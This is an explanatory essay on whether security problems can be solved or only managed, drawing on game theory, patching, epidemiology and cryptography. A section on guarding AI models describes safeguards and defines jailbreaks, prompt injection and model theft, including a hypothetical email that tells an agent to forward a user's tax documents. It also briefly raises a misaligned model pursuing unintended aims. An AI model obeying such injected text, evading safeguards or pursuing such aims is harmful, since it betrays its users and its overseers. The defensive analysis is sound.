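# Adaptive adversaries and the claim that security problems are managed, never solved

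## The claim and the background it needs

Computer security is the work of protecting computer systems and their contents from people who want to steal, spy, disrupt or defraud. Many people who do this work say that its problems are managed and never solved, because opponents adapt to defences. A fraudster who meets a better filter, for example, rewrites the message. An opponent who has a goal, observes the defence and changes method in response is usually called an adaptive adversary.

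The claim is older than today's AI systems. People now make it about these systems too, because the companies that build large AI models have to stop others from tricking, abusing and stealing the models.

### Who makes the claim

In February 2007 Michael Howard, a senior security program manager at Microsoft, wrote a blog post about why Microsoft couldn't simply fix security, a question he kept hearing, when engineers seemed able to fix reliability and scalability (a system's capacity to cope with growing load). *What is it that makes security hard?* says that reliability and scalability problems are "man-vs-machine and machines are stupid", while security is "man-vs-man and humans are intelligent". If a server crashes under heavy traffic, engineers can find the cause and remove it, but attackers respond to a fix by looking for another weak spot. Howard compared the work to an arms race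 and a chess game, in which Microsoft improves its defenses, attackers spend time getting past them, and Microsoft improves them again. He concluded that nobody will ever build a completely secure product, and he gave this as the reason Microsoft revised its rules for writing secure software twice a year. He said he was no expert on reliability, so he took that half of the comparison on trust.

Howard gave a slightly different reason in an interview, Dark Reading's *Microsoft's Happy Bugfinder*. He said that software contains some of the best security practice of the day it ships, but research continues afterward. This argument assumes only that knowledge of attacks keeps growing while the product on the customer's machine stays the same. Unlike the chess game, it doesn't require anyone to respond to Microsoft's latest move.

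The contrast also appears in engineering literature. *Evolving Security* (Griffor, 2016), a chapter of a handbook on system safety and security, says that safety has to cope with an "ever changing operating environment", whereas security "faces an ever evolving adversary".

The best-known slogan on the subject comes from the cryptographer Bruce Schneier: "Security is a process, not a product." In *The Process of Security*, Schneier (2000) complained about customers who trusted each new release or fix to be secure, only to find that it had flaws too. He wanted them to build routines around the products for watching for known weaknesses, reading the logs, responding to break-ins and prosecuting the people responsible. He also wanted them to manage risk instead of trying to avoid threats. He argued that a threat is either avoided or not, but risk comes in amounts, and a company can decide how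 much of it to accept. His example was the credit card industry, which loses a great deal to fraud every year and stays in business.

In *Applied Cryptography*, Schneier had promised protection through mathematics, and he partly apologizes for this in the preface to his later book *Secrets and Lies*. Working as a consultant, he found the weak points in the hardware, the software, the networks and the people, never in the mathematics. He wrote that modern systems have so many parts and connections, some unknown even to their designers, that insecurities always remain.

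Howard and Schneier reach much the same conclusion for different reasons. Howard argues from the intelligence of the opponent, while Schneier argues mostly from the complexity of the systems being defended, and also from a market in which no one can sue a software company for selling an insecure product. Simpler systems or a liability law might weaken Schneier's case but would leave Howard's largely unchanged.

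OpenAI explicitly applied the claim to AI in December 2025. It wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI system reads, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

### Vulnerabilities, patches, attack surfaces and threat models

A login page is enough to explain the basic terms. OWASP's *CRV2 AppThreatModeling*, a teaching guide from a nonprofit that works on web software security, uses a college library's website as its example. Students and staff log in to search for books, and librarians log in to add books and create new users. The login page checks the name and password they enter against a database.

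Suppose the programmer made the page build its database command by pasting in whatever the visitor types. This works when the visitor types a name, as nearly everyone does. But a visitor who knows the database's command language can type part of a command instead. The command then checks a condition that is always true, rather than whether the name and password match, and the page lets the visitor in. Programmers call this SQL injection, after the command language. The programmer's mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an attacker make a system do what its owner forbids. The flaw need not be in the code. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, has collected definitions from NIST, the US standards institute, and these also cover weaknesses in procedures. A librarian who resets a password for anyone who phones and sounds upset is therefore a vulnerability of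 the library too.

A patch is a change to installed software that corrects a problem. Here it would change the login code so that the database never treats typed text as part of a command. Writing the patch may take an afternoon, but getting it onto every machine that runs the software takes much longer, as Souppaya and Scarfone (2022) explain in *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, their advice to large organisations. Each organisation has to learn that the patch exists, test it, find a time when the system can go down, install it and check that the installation worked. Meanwhile the danger usually rises, because attackers also read the patch announcement. Sometimes attackers exploit a flaw before defenders know about it, which is called a zero-day attack.

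An organisation that can't patch yet can accept the risk, put a firewall in front of the weak machine, or switch off the weak feature. It can also buy insurance, pay another company to run the software, or remove the software altogether, which for the library would mean no online login. Souppaya and Scarfone want managers to regard patching as an ordinary cost of doing business, like servicing a fleet of vans. A patch removes one flaw and leaves any others in place.

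NIST's *attack surface* entry defines the term as all the points at which an attacker can try to get into a system, cause an effect on it, or get data out. The library's attack surface includes the login page, the search page, the server's internet connection, and the librarian who answers the telephone. Every new feature for readers is likely to add to it.

A threat model is a description of who the attacker is, what they want, and what they can see and do. One for the library might describe an outsider with no account who wants students' personal details and can send any input to the public pages, but can't access the database directly. Another might describe a student with a valid login who wants a librarian's powers. A third might describe the database administrator, who can already read everything and against whom no login page offers protection. Any claim that the page is secure therefore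 has to specify the attacker.

People also use "threat model" more broadly, for a whole document. The *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026) from W3C, the web standards body, includes in a threat model the threats its engineers have considered and any known responses to them. The claim that security problems are never solved rests on what attackers can do next, so the relevant part of a threat model here is the part about the attacker.

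### How developers guard an AI model

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT is a large collection of numbers, the model weights, which its developer sets by training the model on enormous amounts of text. When a user sends a request, or prompt, a computer uses the weights to work out an answer. The weights contain no list of forbidden topics that a programmer could edit, and no equivalent of the library's table of who may do what, so developers guard the model in several ways at once.

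A developer's safeguards start with the model's own behaviour. After the main training, the developer trains the model further to refuse certain requests, such as requests to write ransomware. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), about GPT-6 Astra, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, lists these refusals as one of several layers. What the model refuses can also depend on the user. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the same model describes training it to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as possibly high-risk.

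Safeguard classifiers are separate AI systems that check requests to a model or its answers and block those they rate as harmful. This is hard because much knowledge is dual use, meaning that it helps both attackers and defenders. Someone asking how to break into a network may be a criminal or a consultant hired by the network's owner to test it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides hacking requests to its model Claude Fable 5 into four groups. Prohibited uses include building ransomware. High-risk dual uses include the consultant's break-in, and Anthropic expects to block them until it can better tell who is asking. Low-risk dual uses include scanning for publicly accessible machines, and benign uses include fixing a known bug. Classifiers can miss harmful requests as well as block harmless ones, so Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless and calls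 this band the safety margin. A wider margin catches more attackers but also frustrates more innocent users.

Because the classifiers are separate from the model, a developer can release the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a published account of the model's capabilities and risks, describes a single model that Anthropic releases in two forms. The form for general use has extra safeguards for subjects such as biology and hacking.

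Developers also monitor accounts. A single request often reveals little, and someone planning harm can spread the work over many conversations that each look unremarkable. Companies therefore review activity both as it happens and afterward, and can act against the accounts involved. For users it considers high-risk, OpenAI has expanded how much activity its monitoring systems examine at once. It also restricts access to some capabilities, and planned to give Astra's most advanced hacking abilities initially to a small group of testers.

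The weights need separate protection, and this work is much more like the library's. In May 2025 Anthropic described more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at skilled attackers who don't work for a government. Two people must authorise access to the weights, and staff computers run only programs on an approved list. A less common measure limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Because the weights are very large, this limit gives defenders time to notice the copying. OpenAI has encrypted the saved copies of Astra and isolated the systems on which it develops the model.

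### Jailbreak, prompt injection, misuse and model theft

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards. A jailbreak that works across a whole class of forbidden requests is called a universal jailbreak.

In a prompt injection, a third-party attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system will read, so that the system acts against its user. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* likens this to phishing, in which fake emails trick people into giving away passwords. In one of the company's hypothetical examples, a user asks an AI agent (a model that can take actions such as sending email) to summarise the unread messages, and one of them contains an instruction to forward the user's tax documents to a stranger.

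Misuse is harmful use of an AI model by a person who has access to it. It does not always involve a jailbreak, because a request can look innocent, or can be one that would be harmless from anyone else.

Model theft means copying a model against its owner's wishes. A thief who copies the weights has the model without the developer's classifiers and account monitoring. A slower method is distillation, which copies part of the model's ability by training another model on its answers.

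### Why it matters whether the claim holds for AI

If the claim holds for jailbreaks, a developer that plans to release a dangerous ability once its researchers have solved jailbreaking would wait forever or, perhaps more likely, lose patience and release it behind whichever defence held up last month. A law requiring a model that nobody can jailbreak would be impossible to meet. Somebody would have to keep paying for the search for new attacks, classifier updates and account monitoring, as with software patching, for as long as the model is in use, even in years when little seems to happen.

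Suppose the claim is wrong about one of these problems, and a design change would solve it. A company that believes the problem is permanent will keep paying for filters and analysts, and will see no point in paying anyone to look for the better design. The belief can sustain itself, because a problem stays unsolved if nobody tries to solve it, and after ten years its persistence looks like proof that it can't be solved.

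The answer may well differ from one problem to the next. Copying a file out of a guarded data centre has little in common with talking a model into an answer it should refuse. OpenAI plans for harm from people who misuse the model and also from the model itself, if it turns out to be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Howard and Schneier did not have a misaligned model in mind as a possible opponent. Whether money spent on this problem now could ever solve it depends partly on whether such a model would count as an opponent in Howard's sense or as something closer to his crashing server.

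## What makes an adversary adaptive

An adaptive adversary needs a goal, sight of the defence, the ability to change method and more than one try. A threat that lacks some of these can still be hard to defend against. NIST's definition of an advanced persistent threat, a skilled and well-funded group that works its way into a chosen organisation, includes nearly the same parts. Such a group pursues its objectives "repeatedly over an extended period" and "adapts to defenders' efforts to resist it".

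### What each part contributes

A thief who wants the personal details of the college library's readers might type part of a database command into the login box, get an error message, reword the command and try again.

A cat walking across the keyboard also enters something new each time. But the cat has no goal, so no error message is better or worse than another, and it will get into the database only by luck. If the login page gave no response, the thief would still want the details but couldn't learn which of her commands had nearly worked. If she had only a ready-made program that sends a single fixed command, the programmer could stop her by blocking that command. And if the library blocked her permanently after one failure, she might learn a lot from the error message but could never use it.

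Defenders can try to hide their defences from attackers, but this is difficult. *Human Adversaries*, an essay by the security blogger scriptjunkie, describes how criminals test their malware against every security product they expect to meet and rewrite it until none of them detects it. Criminals can buy any product that is sold to the public, so the essay advises defenders to keep some of their other measures secret. An investigator who reveals too early that she has recognised one piece of malware gives the intruder time to hide the rest. Attackers can still learn something about a secret defence, because they can usually tell whether an attack worked.

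Weather is not adaptive. Storms recur, and some are far worse than others, but a storm doesn't grow stronger because a town has raised its sea wall. scriptjunkie makes the same point about bridges, since gravity won't change direction or send a commando team to cut the cables. A computer virus that does the same thing on every machine it infects is not adaptive either, however many machines it reaches. Once an antivirus company has a reliable way to recognise it, that method keeps working. If the virus's author releases a new version, the adaptive adversary is the author.

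A fraudster with only one try is harder to classify. Suppose a man phones the library once, pretends to be a lecturer who has lost his password, and leaves the country that night whether or not the trick worked. He can't change his method after a failure, so by the definition he isn't adaptive. But he may have spent a month finding out how the library resets passwords and fitted his method to the defence before he called. If such fraudsters swap notes, they are adaptive as a group even though no member is, because the hundredth caller can draw on the ninety-nine earlier calls.

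### Bacteria, measles and the Red Queen

Bacteria have no goals and know nothing about medicine, yet *Changing Priorities in Vaccinology* reports that resistance has emerged every time doctors have introduced a new antibiotic. The population adapts through selection, without any single bacterium changing its method. In a large population, a few bacteria happen to carry a mutation that lets them survive the drug. The drug kills the others, the survivors multiply, and before long most of the population carries the mutation.

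Strictly speaking, then, bacteria aren't adaptive adversaries, but this hardly matters to a doctor whose patient needs another drug because the old one has stopped working. scriptjunkie lists public health among the fields without an intelligent adversary, where people can rely on simple rules and the necessary actions seldom change. That description fits polio, the essay's example, fairly well, but it fits antibiotics poorly.

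Adaptation by foresight is more flexible than adaptation by selection. A thief who reads that the library will install a new filter in June can prepare for it in May. She can also take steps that are useless on their own because she expects the last one to make them worthwhile. Selection allows neither, because it favours only what helps survival now and can only work with mutations that have already occurred. People use selection too. A spammer who sends thousands of variants and keeps the ones that get through doesn't have to understand the filter.

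Some defences against selection last because selection depends on variation and large numbers. Kennedy and Read (2017), in *Why does drug resistance readily evolve but vaccine resistance does not?*, give two reasons why vaccines have held up better than drugs. Vaccines generally act before an infection takes hold, while drugs usually act on a large population of germs that is already multiplying. Vaccines also tend to produce immune responses against several targets on the germ, while a drug has very few targets. If one germ in a million had a mutation that let it evade the response to a given target, and such mutations were independent, only one in a trillion would evade the responses to two. Kennedy and Read say that in the rare cases where vaccine resistance did evolve, these conditions did not hold.

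The measles virus makes many errors when it copies its genes, but none of the resulting changes has let it escape the vaccine, as influenza does. The vaccine descends from a strain that researchers grew from a schoolboy's infection in 1954, and *Three paradoxical paradigms of measles virus* gives the protection from two doses as 97%. According to *Constraints on the Genetic and Antigenic Variability of Measles Virus*, the vaccine protects against every known genetic type, and in countries with high vaccination coverage nearly all cases are in people who have missed one or more doses.

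In November 2026 the United States nevertheless lost the measles elimination status it had gained in 2000. *US loses measles elimination status* (Wallace, 2026) attributes the loss to outbreaks that followed a fall in vaccination rates. Measles had spread at the highest rate in more than 30 years, according to *US officially loses measles elimination status amid worst outbreak in decades* (AP, 2026). The defence failed because fewer people used it. A problem can therefore need permanent effort even without an adaptive adversary, in this case because each new generation of children needs the vaccine.

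Often both sides evolve. In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen studied how long groups of related species lasted in the fossil record and found that, within a group, a member's chance of extinction stayed roughly constant however long it had already existed. If a group starts with N₀ members and each has a constant extinction rate δ, then about N₀e^(−δt) remain after time t. This is odd if adaptation makes a species better at surviving, because older species should then be safer than new ones.

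Van Valen's explanation, the Red Queen hypothesis, is that a large part of any species' environment consists of other species, which are also adapting. Foxes become faster, but so do hares, so the foxes catch no more than before. The name comes from *Through the Looking-Glass*, where the Red Queen tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can just to stay where she is.

This closely resembles the arms race that security engineers describe. Vermeij and Roopnarine (2013), in *Reining in the Red Queen*, argue against treating arms races as a law of all such contests, even in biology. In their simple evolutionary game, all three species kept adapting in only a very small minority of the possible outcomes. Whether a contest becomes an arms race depends on what each side gains and loses. Game theorists can stipulate these gains and losses, but biologists can seldom write them down.

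### The inspection game

Game theorists began studying inspection in the 1960s to work out how to check that countries were keeping arms control agreements. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) lists later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance. The same reasoning applies to a company that can check its computer logs each day and an intruder who can copy its customer files each day.

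Suppose the intruder gains 10 if nobody checks and loses 90 if the company catches him. A check costs the company 1 and prevents a loss of 50.

| | Intruder attacks | Intruder stays away |
|---|---|---|
| **Company checks** | company −1, intruder −90 | company −1, intruder 0 |
| **Company doesn't check** | company −50, intruder +10 | company 0, intruder 0 |

If the company checks every day, the intruder stays away. The company is then paying 1 a day for checks that find nothing, so it stops checking. The intruder comes back, the company starts checking again, and the cycle repeats.

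They can settle only if each chooses at random, with odds that leave the other nothing to gain by changing. Game theorists call a pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing alone. It is a pure equilibrium if each player has one definite move, and a mixed one if the players choose by chance. Say the company checks with probability p. An attack is then worth, on average,

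10(1 − p) − 90p = 10 − 100p

to the intruder. This is zero when p is 0.1. If the company checks less often than that, the intruder should attack every day, and if it checks more often he should never attack. Now say the intruder attacks with probability q. Checking costs the company 1 in any case, and not checking costs it 50q on average. The two are equal when q is 1/50. In equilibrium, therefore, the company checks on 10% of days and the intruder attacks on 2%.

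Since the company misses nine attacks in ten, it suffers a successful attack on 1.8% of days for as long as the game goes on. Checking a little more often wouldn't eliminate these attacks, because if attacks came on fewer than 2% of days, checks would cost more than they saved, the company would cut back, and attacking would become profitable again.

Raising the penalty doesn't reduce the attack rate. If the intruder loses 190 when the company catches him, an attack is worth 10 − 200p, and the company needs to check on only 5% of days. But the penalty isn't part of the company's own calculation, so the attack rate stays at 2%. Successful attacks rise slightly, to 1.9% of days, because there are fewer checks. *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (Tsebelis, 1990) draws this conclusion about crime in general and recommends changing the payoffs of the police instead. In the example, that could mean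 making checks cheaper. The attack rate falls to 1% if a check costs 0.5, to 0.2% if it costs 0.1, and to zero if it is free.

People don't follow this reasoning exactly. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009), 196 people played a version of the game for money. Some could steal from each other, and others could pay to inspect them. A theft brought 5 points, and the punishment was 6 points in one half of the session and 25 in the other. In theory, the higher punishment should have cut inspections from 83% to 20% and left thefts at 50%. Inspections actually fell by less, and thefts fell too. Rauhut and Junker think punishment deterred theft because the players couldn't reason all the way to the equilibrium. A professional who attacks companies every day may come closer to the equilibrium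 than the volunteers did, so relying on this effect would be risky.

The result also holds only if neither side can make a binding promise. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector who publicly commits to checking at the equilibrium rate, and uses something like a roulette wheel so that others can verify the odds. The other player then obeys the rules for as long as inspections remain. In the example, the company would announce that it checks on 10% of days, or slightly more to give the intruder a definite reason to stay away. Attacks would stop, and the company's average cost would fall from 1 a day to about 0.1. A higher penalty would now help as well, because the company could promise fewer checks. The company would find the promise hard to keep after a year without attacks, because each check would look like a waste of money.

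When checks are free, the company doesn't need a promise to keep it checking. Checking leaves it better off on days when the intruder attacks and no worse off on other days, so it never has a reason to stop. A defence is dominant if it is the best choice whatever the attacker does. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes strongly dominant strategies, which always do better than every alternative, from weakly dominant ones, which sometimes only tie. Free checking is weakly dominant because it makes no difference on days without an attack.

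With a dominant defence in place, the attacker can work out his best reply once and gains nothing by changing it later. That reply may still be to attack. If a free check caught only 5% of attacks, the company should still use it every day. But an attack would be worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5 to the intruder, so he would attack every day too.

### Matching pennies and FlipIt

The company and the intruder kept cycling through the same moves because their game has no pure equilibrium. The simplest such game is matching pennies. Ann and Bob each lay down a coin, and Ann wins if the coins show the same side, while Bob wins if they differ. If Ann plays heads, Bob's best response is tails. Ann then does best to switch to tails, Bob to heads, and Ann back to heads. Whatever pair of moves they reach, the loser wants to change. They can escape the cycle only if each plays heads or tails at random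 with equal probability.

Cycles like this are common in larger games. *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* (Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer, 2017) examined two-player games with randomly chosen payoffs. When each player had ten moves and their interests were strongly opposed (a correlation of −0.7 between their payoffs), 97.3% of games had at least one cycle of best responses. The paper also simulated players using six learning methods, some much more sophisticated than replying to the last move. The more a game's best responses ran in cycles, the less often these players settled down, though one method quite often led to a mixed equilibrium.

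Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026), in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, give a formula for the chance that a random game has a pure equilibrium when one player's gain is the other's loss. With n moves each, the chance is (n!)²/(2n − 1)!, which is two in three for two moves but only about one in 9,000 for ten. Real security contests don't have random payoffs, and someone who designs a system may be able to choose rules that avoid the cycles. These results only suggest that a designer who doesn't consider this when choosing the rules shouldn't expect the contest to settle by itself.

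van Dijk and colleagues designed FlipIt for contests in which the attacker sometimes wins completely. Three of the four authors worked for RSA, a security company that had itself suffered a serious break-in. In the game, an attacker and a defender compete for something like a password or a server. Either can take control at any moment by paying a fixed cost, as when a thief steals a password or its owner resets it. Neither player can see who is in control except by making a move. A player's score is the share of time in control minus the average spent on moves. The game has no last round, so control can change hands without end.

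The paper also ranks attackers' adaptiveness by how much they know about the defender. The least adaptive attacker learns nothing. The next knows the defender's average rate of play before the game starts but learns nothing during it, like the fraudster who prepared for a month and then made a single call. More adaptive attackers learn, each time they move, when the defender last moved, and the most adaptive learn the full history of the game.

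This knowledge can help an attacker a great deal. If the library resets its passwords exactly every 30 days, an attacker who knows the date of the last reset can steal the new password just after the next one and keep control for nearly the whole month. If the library instead resets at random times, so that a reset is equally likely in the next hour however long ago the last one was, knowing that date doesn't help the attacker predict the next reset. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that the attacker's best strategy against this defence is to move at regular intervals and ignore the feedback, so the ability to adapt gives the attacker no advantage even though the library hasn't hidden anything.

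The attacker's share of control depends on how much each player's moves cost. Suppose both players move at regular intervals from a random starting date, and each move costs as much as ten days of control are worth. In equilibrium, each player moves every 20 days, has control half the time, and spends as much on moves as that control is worth. If the defender's cost per move falls to the value of one day of control, the defender still moves every 20 days, but the attacker moves only every 200 days and has control 5% of the time.

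If the defender resets more often than every 20 days, the attacker should give up altogether. A theft falls on average halfway between two resets, so it brings less than the ten days' worth that it costs. To deter an attacker who can see the resets and strike right after each one, the defender would have to reset more often than every ten days. As in the inspection game, cheap defence reduces attacks.

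### Known payoffs and a fixed list of moves

All these calculations require each side to know what the other stands to gain and lose. Rauhut and Junker question whether people know this. The company arrived at 10% because it knew an attack was worth 10 to the intruder. If the files were worth 30 to him, checks on 10% of days would leave each attack with an average profit of 18, and he would attack every day. The company would need to check on 25% of days. And if the intruder lives in a country that will never arrest him, so that he loses nothing when caught, an attack remains profitable unless the company checks every day.

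The players also choose from a fixed list of moves. Van Dijk and colleagues suggest an extension in which the attacker can use either a published flaw or a zero-day, and the defender can either patch the machine or reinstall all its software. Only reinstalling removes an attacker who got in with a zero-day. This is more realistic, but the players still know from the start that there are two kinds of attack and two kinds of response. When play cycles through a fixed list, old moves also return, so a defender who keeps the old defences ready will be prepared.

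Real attackers can add to the game's list of moves. Suppose the intruder finds a way to copy the files without leaving a trace in the logs. He now gains 10 from every attack and the company loses 50, however often it checks the logs. The company has to invent a new kind of check, and the equilibrium of the old game can't be used to predict how long that will take or whether the intruder will have found another method by then.

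A dominant defence has the same weakness if it is dominant only over the attacks that somebody listed. Free log checks stop being dominant once there is an attack that leaves no log entry but that a different kind of check would catch. Some defences don't depend on a list. The patch to the library's login page stops the database from running any command typed into the login box, including commands that haven't been invented yet. New commands won't get the thief in through that box, but she can still phone the librarian and try to get access that way.

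## What "solved" and "managed" can mean

Whether a patch to a college library's login page solves the problem depends on what the problem is. If it is SQL injection through the login box, the patch solves it. If it is the theft of readers' details, the patch closes one route and leaves others open. People who say that security problems are never solved seldom define the problem this precisely or say what would count as a solution.

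### Five outcomes

Work against an attack can end in at least five ways. The table runs from the best outcome for the defender to the worst.

| Outcome | What it would look like at the library | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Proved impossible under a stated threat model | A proof shows that nothing an outsider types into the login box can run as a command | Solved |
| Designed out of new systems | Programming tools keep typed text apart from commands, so new login pages don't have the flaw | Solved |
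| Made unprofitable | Readers' details sell for less than it costs to steal them | Not solved, though attacks stop |
| Held at a tolerable level by continuing effort | Staff read the logs every day, and thieves get in about once a year | Managed |
| Getting worse | Staff work as hard as before, and thieves get in more often each year | Neither |

A proof and a better design both end the contest between attacker and defender, so they count as solutions. The better design may take years to reach every machine, and somebody has to keep patching the old ones until it does. Low prices for stolen records don't end the contest, because the thief can still get in and will come back if the records become more valuable or the theft becomes cheaper, even if nobody finds a new flaw.

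Some people set the standard for "solved" much higher than this. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) quotes the computer scientist Fred Schneider's definition of a secure system as one that defends against "all possible attacks, including those unknown to the defender". By that standard, the claim that security is never solved is true but trivial, because hardly anything that people can use would pass. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) gives an example of something that might pass, a computer buried in concrete thirty feet underground, where its contents are perfectly safe but nobody can read them.

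The standard for "solved" can also be very low. *Computer Security*, a magazine essay, compares computer networks to big cities, where there is always crime but people still go about their day in reasonable safety. It predicts that software will always have holes and argues for systems that resist hacking, since hack-proof ones are out of reach. If reasonable safety counts as "solved", then credit card fraud was solved long ago, because banks and shops make money despite it, and the claim that security problems are never solved is false. That claim is worth debating only if "solved" means that a proof or a design has ended the contest between attackers and defenders.

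### A cipher, a disease and a lock

The one-time pad is a cipher in which the sender and receiver share a random key as long as the message and use it only once. Suppose they number the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25 and add each letter of the key to the matching letter of the message, starting again at 0 after 25. With the key FGFI, the message SELL becomes XKQT. An eavesdropper who intercepts XKQT can try every key, but this doesn't help her. The key FGFI gives SELL, the key QWFQ gives HOLD, and for every other four-letter word there is a key that gives that word. Since all keys are equally likely, the intercepted text leaves her exactly as uncertain as before:

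P(message | intercepted text) = P(message)

The American mathematician Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that a one-time pad, used correctly, hides a message's contents from an eavesdropper. The proof holds even if she has unlimited time and any computer, including ones nobody has built yet, so she gains nothing by changing her method.

The proof assumes that the key is random, secret and never reused. During the Second World War the Soviet Union issued some pages of key twice, and American codebreakers used the repetition to read at least parts of about 3,000 secret messages. The pad also doesn't hide a message's length or stop someone on the line from altering it. The key has to be as long as all the messages combined, so most people use modern ciphers with short keys, whose security nobody has proved outright.

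Proofs about software depend on their assumptions in the same way. Researchers proved that seL4, the small core of an operating system, lets stored information flow only where its security policy allows. *SoK* (2024), a survey of guarantees in software security, reports that the Spectre flaw in processors violated this property five years later. Spectre leaks information through side effects that occur when a processor runs instructions early, before it is certain they are needed. The model behind the proof did not include these side effects.

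Health workers eradicated smallpox by vaccinating the people around each case until the virus had nobody left to infect. The last person to catch it naturally fell ill in Somalia in 1977, and the World Health Organization declared it eradicated in 1980, though nobody had proved that it couldn't return. Countries stopped routine vaccination against smallpox, whereas each new generation of children still needs to be vaccinated against measles. This is close to designing a problem out, although the health workers removed the threat and left people as vulnerable to the virus as ever.

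That vulnerability matters if somebody brings the virus back. Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, still hold official stocks, and in 2018 Canadian researchers reported that they had built horsepox, a related virus, from DNA ordered by mail. Natural smallpox is a solved problem, but governments still manage the threat of smallpox as a weapon by paying for guarded freezers and vaccine stockpiles.

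For a long time, the Bramah lock seemed to belong at the top of the scale. From 1790, the London lockmaker Joseph Bramah's shop displayed a padlock in its window and offered 200 guineas to anyone who could pick it. Nobody collected the money until 1851, when Alfred Hobbs, an American locksmith who had come over for the Great Exhibition, opened the lock after 51 hours of work spread over 16 days.

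An unpickable lock would go sixty-one years without a winner, but so might a lock that takes an expert two weeks to pick, if few experts have two weeks to spare. An unbroken record is therefore evidence that a lock is unpickable, but not proof, and the evidence is stronger if many skilled people have tried hard and stood to gain a lot. Hobbs showed that the lock could be picked, but not that picking it would be profitable. Burglars rarely get 51 hours alone with a lock, so this one had probably always belonged in the table's "unprofitable" row.

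More recent experts have made Bramah's mistake. *Conclusions*, the last chapter of a textbook on security engineering, describes two beliefs that did not last. Smartcard makers thought it was physically impossible to extract the secret keys from their chips, and printers thought that forging a hologram took a physics PhD and $20 million of equipment.

### Why companies stop short of zero

A company that could eliminate an attack might still sensibly decide not to. Gordon and Loeb work out how much it should spend. Let v be the chance that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing more on security, L the loss if it does succeed, and z the extra spending. In its simplest form, one of their formulas for the remaining chance of a breach is

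S(z) = v/(az + 1)

where a measures how much protection a dollar buys. The company's total expected cost is L × S(z) + z. It should keep spending until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected loss:

avL/(az + 1)² = 1, so z = (√(avL) − 1)/a

Suppose an attack is certain to come, v is 0.5, a is 0.00001 and the loss L is $1,000,000. Then avL is 5, and the best spending is about $123,600.

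| Spending | Chance of breach | Expected loss | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| $123,600 | 22% | $223,600 | $347,200 |
| $400,000 | 10% | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| $900,000 | 5% | $50,000 | $950,000 |

If the company cut the chance of a breach to 10%, it would be no better off than if it did nothing. Getting to 5% would cost nearly twice as much as doing nothing.

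The best spending here is about 25% of the $500,000 that the company would otherwise expect to lose. Gordon and Loeb prove that it never exceeds 1/e of that expected loss, or about 37%, for two families of breach functions: v/(az + 1)^b with b at least 1, and v^(az + 1). *Coordination in Network Security Games* (Lelarge, 2012) extends the bound to every breach function that never rises with spending and is log-convex, meaning that each extra dollar removes no larger a proportion of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. To prove this, let r be the expected loss that remains at the best spending z. Log-convexity gives vL ≥ r × e^(z/r). With x = z/r, z/(vL) is therefore at most xe^(−x), which never exceeds 1/e.

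The bound isn't universal. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* constructs breach functions that meet all the original conditions but put the best spending close to 50% of the expected loss. If one technical condition is relaxed, it can come close to 100%.

The model also isn't evidence that security problems are never solved, because it assumes this. Gordon and Loeb stipulate that no finite amount of money makes a vulnerable system perfectly secure. Willemson objects that some threats can be removed completely at a finite price, and gives the example of hiring a hit man to kill a lone attacker. A more common method is to redesign the system. In the earlier example, the company's lowest total cost was $347,200, so a $300,000 redesign that removed the flaw would cost it less.

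The case for a redesign gets stronger over several years, because ordinary protection wears out. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) assumes that protection loses a fixed share of its value each year as technology ages. If that share were 20%, the company would have to spend about $24,700 a year to keep the chance of a breach at 22%. If it stopped paying, the chance would rise to 31% in three and a half years. Attacks in this model come in bursts, so the company benefits from spending more after an attack. It has to keep spending even though the attackers don't adapt to its defences.

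Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, model an attacker who responds to the defence. He gives up once the chance of success per attempt is no higher than 1 − e^(−c/G), where c is his cost per attempt and G is his gain from a success. In one of their examples, an attempt costs him 1, and a success brings him 10 and costs the defender 10. When three in four attempts would succeed, he makes about two. As the defence improves, he at first makes more attempts, up to almost four, then gives up when the success rate falls to 9.5%. The defender's cheapest option is to spend the 6.9 needed to get it that low. Under the Gordon-Loeb formula, which ignores the attacker's response, she would spend only 1.7.

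But if better tools halve the cost of each attempt, the attacker gives up only when the success rate falls to 4.9%. Getting it that low would cost the defender 14.4, more than she stands to lose. The attacks therefore start again, even though her system is as strong as it was before.

Besides the cost of the defence itself, a business may tolerate some attacks because stopping them would drive away honest customers. Patrick McKenzie, in *The optimal amount of fraud is non-zero*, discusses purchases made with stolen card numbers, which cost the world roughly $10 billion to $20 billion a year. In the United States, the shop usually bears the loss. It could stop most of this fraud by insisting on a handshake from every customer, but it would lose most of its honest customers too. Even an extra box on the checkout form drives some of them away. A check that costs nothing to run can therefore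 lose a shop more in sales than it saves in fraud, whereas in the inspection game a free check was always worth making.

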